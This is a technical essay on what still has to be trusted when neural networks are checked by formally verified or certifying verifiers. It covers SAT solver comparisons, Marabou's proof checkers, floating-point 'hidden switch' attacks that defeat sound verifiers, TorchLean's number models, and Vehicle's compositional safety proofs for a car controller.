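Researchers have worked on certifying and formally verified SAT solvers for much longer than on the equivalent neural network verifiers, and they can compare SAT solvers directly on the same competition problems. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024), who develop the leading unverified solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL, call IsaSAT "the only competitive fully verified SAT solver". Mathias Fleury developed IsaSAT and proved it correct in Isabelle.

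Fleury compared it with Kissat on the problems of the 2021 SAT Competition, and published the results in *IsaSAT Releases*:

| Solver | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat | 137 | 146 | 283 |
| IsaSAT | 69 | 68 | 137 |

IsaSAT solved slightly less than half as many problems as Kissat, which had finished second in the competition. Fleury considers the comparison unfair because IsaSAT at the time had no inprocessing, which repeatedly simplifies the formula during the search. He regards inprocessing as necessary for most competition problems. If he is right, its absence explains much of the gap, rather than slow code.

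Later work supports this only in part, because it changed two things. *A More Pragmatic CDCL for IsaSAT and Targetting LLVM* extended the proved algorithm to cover inprocessing and switched to generating code for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The new version solves 4 times more problems from the 2022 competition than the original IsaSAT, and 4.5 times more than any other verified solver. These factors don't show how many problems it would solve from the 2021 set, since the problems differ and the original version may not be the one in the table.

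In 2021 the formally verified solver IsaSAT came first in one race of the EDA Challenge, a contest on problems from electronic design automation. According to the University of Twente (2021), this was the first time a formally verified solver had won a competition against unverified ones. IsaSAT first entered the main SAT Competition in 2022 (Biere and Fleury, 2022).

It also competed in the main track in 2024. The slides *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) list a version of Kissat as the winner on satisfiable problems, with 153 solved. In the 2025 competition, the best solver on satisfiable problems solved 173, and CaDiCaL led on unsatisfiable ones with 161. These totals can't be compared with IsaSAT's 137 because the problems change from year to year. The 2021 table remains the clearest direct comparison, but it is out of date for both solvers.

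In the certifying approach, a verified checker such as cake_lpr, whose correctness proof extends down to the machine code, can confirm the UNSAT answers of the fastest solver that writes proofs. The only UNSAT answers left unconfirmed are those whose proofs are faulty or too slow to check.

Checking time can change which solver is best. According to Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025), CaDiCaL is slower than Kissat at solving alone, but its combined time for producing and checking proofs is much shorter. The proof format is a likely reason. A DRAT proof lists the clauses the solver derived, and the checker must find the earlier clauses that justify each one. An LRAT proof also lists the justifying clauses, which CaDiCaL can record as it solves. This saves the checker a search, just as contradiction vectors save the Imandra checker from solving each leaf.

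IsaSAT runs on efficient arrays, and an Isabelle proof shows that these are equivalent to the simpler structures used in the main soundness proof. A checker like the one in Imandra could use the same approach to replace its slow lists. However, SAT proofs contain no real numbers, so a SAT checker never has to choose between fast rounded arithmetic and slow exact arithmetic. Developers of neural network verifiers will need to measure for themselves how much time exact arithmetic adds.

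## What still has to be trusted

A soundness theorem covers only some of the steps between a trained network and a safe product. Someone exports the network to a file and writes down a property. A program turns both into a query and searches for an answer, and the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds its numbers. Every step without a proof or a check belongs to the trusted base, because an error there can make the final claim false.

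The table shows whether each of these links is proved, checked or assumed in five systems. "Proved" means that a machine-checked theorem covers the link, "checked" means that a program confirms it again for each answer, and "assumed" means that users have to trust it. The Isabelle column describes a program generated from a complete development of interval bound propagation (IBP), although nobody seems to have published all the parts of such a development together. The TorchLean column describes TorchLean's own IBP on supported operations, because TorchLean's strongest theorem is about that method.

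| Link | Marabou, C++ checker | Marabou, Imandra checker | Code generated from Isabelle | Dafny certifier | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model export | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed | proved if the network is written in TorchLean |
| Property file | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed (radius only) | assumed |
| Encoding as a query | assumed | assumed | proved | proved | proved |
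| Search for an answer | checked | checked | proved | proved | proved |
| Certificate parser | no file | assumed | no certificate | no certificate | no certificate |
| Checker or verifier code | assumed | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Proof assistant | not used | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Code generator or compiler | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Arithmetic of the program | assumed | proved (exact) | proved (exact) | proved (exact) | assumed for ordinary floats |
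| Arithmetic of the deployed network | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Hardware | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |

The C++ checker needs no certificate file because it is a class inside Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou builds the proof tree during the search and starts the checker after an UNSAT result.

The proof assistants differ in how much code their users have to trust. Isabelle and Lean check every proof with a small kernel. Dafny translates programs into logical formulas, which it sends to Z3, a large, unverified SMT solver. None of the five systems is proved correct down to its machine code, although the SAT checker cake_lpr is. Trusting these tools is probably the least worrying assumption in the table. Many people use them for unrelated work, and a bug would cause a false UNSAT only if it turned a rejection into an acceptance.

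### The network file and the property file

Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX and properties in one called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neither has a formal semantics, so nobody can prove that a tool reads them correctly. The ONNX documentation explains the convolution operator in one sentence, without a formula, and refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of some other operators. A working group has started on a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems.

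Export can also change the network. Some exporters run the network once and record the operations, so they can miss a branch that run did not take, as George and colleagues warn in *TorchLean*.

Property files are error-prone for other reasons. A VNN-LIB file describes the case that must not occur, so its author has to negate the property by hand. The format also has no way to abbreviate, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines.

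A mistake in the query can make a valid proof useless. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the example network's output y can lie in [0.5, 5]. The correct answer is SAT, but the engineer swaps the two limits, so the query requires y to be at least 5 and at most 0.5. The contradiction vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) passes the leaf check, because 2·f2 − f1 − y is at most 2 − 0 − 5 = −3. The UNSAT answer is correct for the query as written. In Isabelle, Brucker and Stell's function for building intervals would sort the two numbers, which would correct this particular mistake.

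### Who computes the first bounds

The soundness theorem for the Imandra checker takes the encoded query as given, including its bounds. The user's property supplies the bounds on inputs and outputs, but the verifier computes the bounds on hidden neurons by propagating the input bounds forward through the network when it builds the query.

The checker doesn't repeat this calculation. In the code that Desmartin and colleagues published, the checking function takes the bounds as arguments and changes them only at splits. Imandra reads the equations, bounds and constraints from the same JSON file as the proof tree, so the verifier being checked also supplies the statement to prove.

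One wrong bound can therefore lead to a false UNSAT, much as a false interval could in TorchLean's node certificates. Take the query whether y can lie in [0.5, 5] again, this time with the limits in the right order. Suppose a bug makes the verifier use the lower end of x2 instead of the upper end when it computes the upper bound of z2 = x2 − x1, which gives z2 ≤ 0 and hence f2 ≤ 0. The certificate needs only one leaf, with the weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0):

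2·f2 − f1 − y ≤ 2·0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The checker accepts, and the theorem remains true, because no solution has both f2 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.5. But the real network has a counterexample at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where f2 = 1 and y = 1, and the false bound f2 ≤ 0 excludes it before the proof begins.

Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the main search, leaves a similar gap. Isac and colleagues state that it runs before proof production starts and that their proofs don't cover it. When preprocessing alone settles a query, Marabou returns UNSAT without a certificate, as it did for some queries in the Imandra evaluation.

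The JSON parser has to be trusted only to read the equations and bounds correctly, because an error there may lead the checker to prove a statement about a different network. If the parser garbles the proof tree, the checker tests the garbled tree and either rejects it or finds that it is still a valid proof.

A verified checker could close the gap by reading the weights and the input region itself, building the equations, and running one pass of IBP, which takes little computation compared with checking thousands of leaves. If Marabou had started from tighter bounds than IBP produces, some of its proofs would then fail until it added evidence for those bounds. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem beyond the encoded query towards the user's specification.

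Until then, a user can test the encoding by running the network on sample inputs and comparing every hidden value with its bound. The input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 would expose the error in the example. Such tests can't prove that all bounds are correct, but they might well catch a gross sign error.

### Sound proofs and unsound deployments

The theorems in the table are about networks that compute with real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even if the verifier itself rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Those outputs can depend on the precision of the numbers as well as on the order of additions, which caused the problem for interval propagation.

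An attacker can use the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic as a hidden switch. Consider a neuron that adds the constants 2^24, 1 and −2^24 from left to right. The result is 1 in exact or 64-bit arithmetic, but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24.

Let d be the output of this neuron, and suppose the example network returns y + 4·(1 − d) instead of y. Over the real numbers d equals 1, so the output is still y. Query A, which asks whether the output can lie in [4, 5], is still UNSAT, and exact IBP and Marabou-style certificates can both prove it. But in a 32-bit deployment d is 0, so at x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5, where y is 0.5, the network returns 4.5, which is in the forbidden range.

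Szász and colleagues built such switches into a classifier for handwritten digits that other researchers had trained to be robust. In two versions the switch reacts to the precision, and in three to the order of additions. Each version classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly with its switch off and 0.11% with it on. One of the order-dependent versions fails in PyTorch on a GPU when it receives one image at a time but works normally with ten at once, because the batch size changes the order of additions.

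They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to check whether the altered networks were robust around 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should not certify robustness for any of the images.

| Switch | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

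The hardest version adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again. This order gives 512, but the result is 0 if the huge number comes first or second. None of the eight test environments used such an order, so this row shows a possible failure rather than an observed one. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because users rarely know which orders their software can choose. The precision row is more troubling in practice, since it is ordinary to run a verifier in 64-bit and the network in 32-bit arithmetic.

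Mathematical results from Szász and colleagues explain the failures. If a verifier uses interval arithmetic and adds numbers in the order that gives the smallest possible output, its lower bound is valid for every order. If that order is unknown, the bound isn't guaranteed to be valid, and simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order is NP-hard, but they have not proved this.

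The Imandra, Isabelle, Dafny and TorchLean theorems in the table are all about exact real numbers, so they remain true for a network with a hidden switch.

The attacks undercut the claim that a deployed classifier is robust because a verifier has proved it. They also show the limits of exact arithmetic in a checker, which keeps rounding errors out of the check but not out of the deployed network.

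How much rounding matters depends on where the weights come from. The switches need deliberately chosen weights, and Murray's tests of ordinary networks with the Dafny certifier found failures only at tiny radii. Rounding is probably a minor risk for a company that trains its own network, though nobody has proved this in general. If it buys the network instead, the supplier may have planted a switch.

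The remedy for IBP in Isabelle is to copy the deployed network's rounding and order of operations, which is difficult with current tools. ONNX files don't record the order of operations, and according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the standard ONNX runtime doesn't let users fix which algorithm it selects. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of order if no sum overflows, but it requires different verification methods. Murray's floating-point test for the Dafny certifier instead allows for every order, which makes the bounds looser.

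### TorchLean's number models and GPU assumptions

TorchLean doesn't treat "the network" as a single function. Its developers define several kinds of numbers and require each claim to name the one it is about:

| Numbers | Purpose | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems about the network | Lean proofs |
| Rounded real numbers | Theorems about rounding error | Lean proofs that combine the errors of single operations |
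| Bit-level 32-bit floats | Running the network inside Lean's logic | Proved to match the rounded real numbers for core arithmetic, unless a number overflows or becomes NaN |
| Lean's ordinary floats | Fast execution | Assumed |
| GPU code | Faster execution | Assumed, with tests |

For functions such as the exponential, TorchLean can also call the external libraries Arb and FLINT, which compute rigorous bounds. Lean doesn't prove these bounds, and George and colleagues list them as a separate assumption.

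A user can combine the rows of the table. For example, a theorem about real numbers might give a gap of 0.3 between the winning score and its closest rival. If another theorem shows that rounding changes the gap by at most 0.01, the rounded network still has a gap of at least 0.29. The user still has to assume that the actual processor matches the bit-level arithmetic.

This method would not accept the example network with the hidden switch. Neuron d is 1 in real arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so any valid bound on its rounding error must be at least 1. The output multiplies this error by 4. IBP places the exact output at 2 or below. With an error of 4 added to that bound, a user can no longer rule out the range [4, 5].

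On a GPU, TorchLean calls code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. What each operation should compute is specified in Lean, and George and colleagues assume that the GPU code approximately agrees with that specification, under conditions on data types, memory layout, rounding mode, the order of additions and whether repeated runs give the same result. They acknowledge that parallel sums may use a different order each time and that Nvidia's libraries may switch between implementations.

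TorchLean's manual treats a successful GPU run as engineering evidence, not as a proof. It states its assumptions about the GPU, so a user knows which conditions to test, but those assumptions can be false. If the GPU adds numbers in an order that the specification doesn't allow, TorchLean's theorems don't apply to that run.

### Does a small checker mean a smaller trusted base?

Compared with an ordinary verifier, a small checker does shrink the trusted base, because users no longer have to trust the search. The comparison with a verified verifier comes out differently. In the table, Marabou with Imandra and the Isabelle program differ in only three links:

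- An unproved solver searches for the answer in one system and a proved program in the other. Users don't have to trust an unproved search in either case.
- Imandra receives its query from Marabou, whereas the Isabelle theorem is about the network's own layers.
- Imandra needs a parser for the query and the certificate. The Isabelle program has no certificate, although it still needs to read the network.

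On these links, the verified verifier has the smaller trusted base, even if its code is much longer. Once a program has a proof, its length hardly matters for trust. Both routes require users to read the theorem and its definitions, and to trust the proof assistant and the compiler. A checker's short code mainly makes the proof easier to write. A checker can also be short because it relies on other software for the hard work, as the checker for bare proof trees relies on Gurobi.

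A certificate checker that read the network and computed its own first bounds would remove most of the disadvantage. Several independent programs can also check the same certificate file, an advantage that the table doesn't show. Desmartin and colleagues note that others could rebuild their checker in Isabelle, Lean or Rocq. If two such checkers shared no proof assistant, compiler or number library, a bug in one checker's tools would let a false proof past both only if the other's tools had a matching bug. Repeating a verified verifier's answer in another proof assistant would require a whole second verifier.

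Neither certifying verifiers nor formally verified verifiers remove the assumptions about export, properties, deployed arithmetic and hardware. These assumptions may well be the largest risks for a real product, since an engineer is more likely to specify the wrong input range than to encounter a bug in Isabelle's kernel.

### Vehicle and the rest of the system

A network is usually part of a larger system, and Vehicle is a language for specifying what the network must do for that system to have the required property. Users can write the specification in the units of the original problem, such as speeds and distances, and describe how the software converts them into the network's inputs. Vehicle then translates the specification into a training objective, queries for Marabou and definitions for a proof assistant. Using a single specification reduces the risk that an engineer verifies one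 property with a hand-written query and relies on a slightly different one elsewhere.

Vehicle originally supported only the proof assistant Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) adds support for Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. The paper splits the proof about a system into two parts. A neural network verifier proves that the network N has a property ψ, and a proof assistant proves that the whole system is safe with any controller that has ψ. Together, these imply that the system is safe with N.

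Their example is a car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind. Let p be its distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity and w the wind. The sensor reads r = p + e, where the error e is at most 0.25 in either direction, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step. Primes mark later steps:

p′ = p + v + w′

v′ = v + c, where c is the network's output for the readings r′ and r.

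The property ψ requires |c + 2·r′ − r| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The output is then c = r − 2·r′ + d, where d is smaller than 1.25 in size. Inserting this into the formula for the next position, p″ = p′ + v′ + w″, makes the old positions and velocities cancel:

p″ = (w″ − w′) + e − 2·e′ + d.

The four terms sum to less than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3, so the car is less than 3 units from the middle. Its next reading is therefore below 3.25 in absolute value, and ψ applies again at the next step. By induction, this holds forever if it holds at the start. Neural network verifiers that simulate the system step by step usually cover only a limited time.

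Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in all four proof assistants. They also used Rocq to prove the long-term safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. Teuber and colleagues had earlier split proofs in the same way, but joined the two parts by a pen-and-paper argument.

The final theorem still depends on the verifier's answer about ψ. If that answer comes from Marabou without a checked certificate, the theorem about the car also depends on all the assumptions about Marabou. Vehicle's translation must also be trusted, and Desmartin and colleagues propose a certified version of it as future work.

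The real-number gap also affects the car. The four terms use up all 3 units, so the proof does not cover a deployed network whose rounding pushes d past 1.25. An engineer could verify a stricter limit of 1.24 and show separately that rounding changes the output by at most 0.01.
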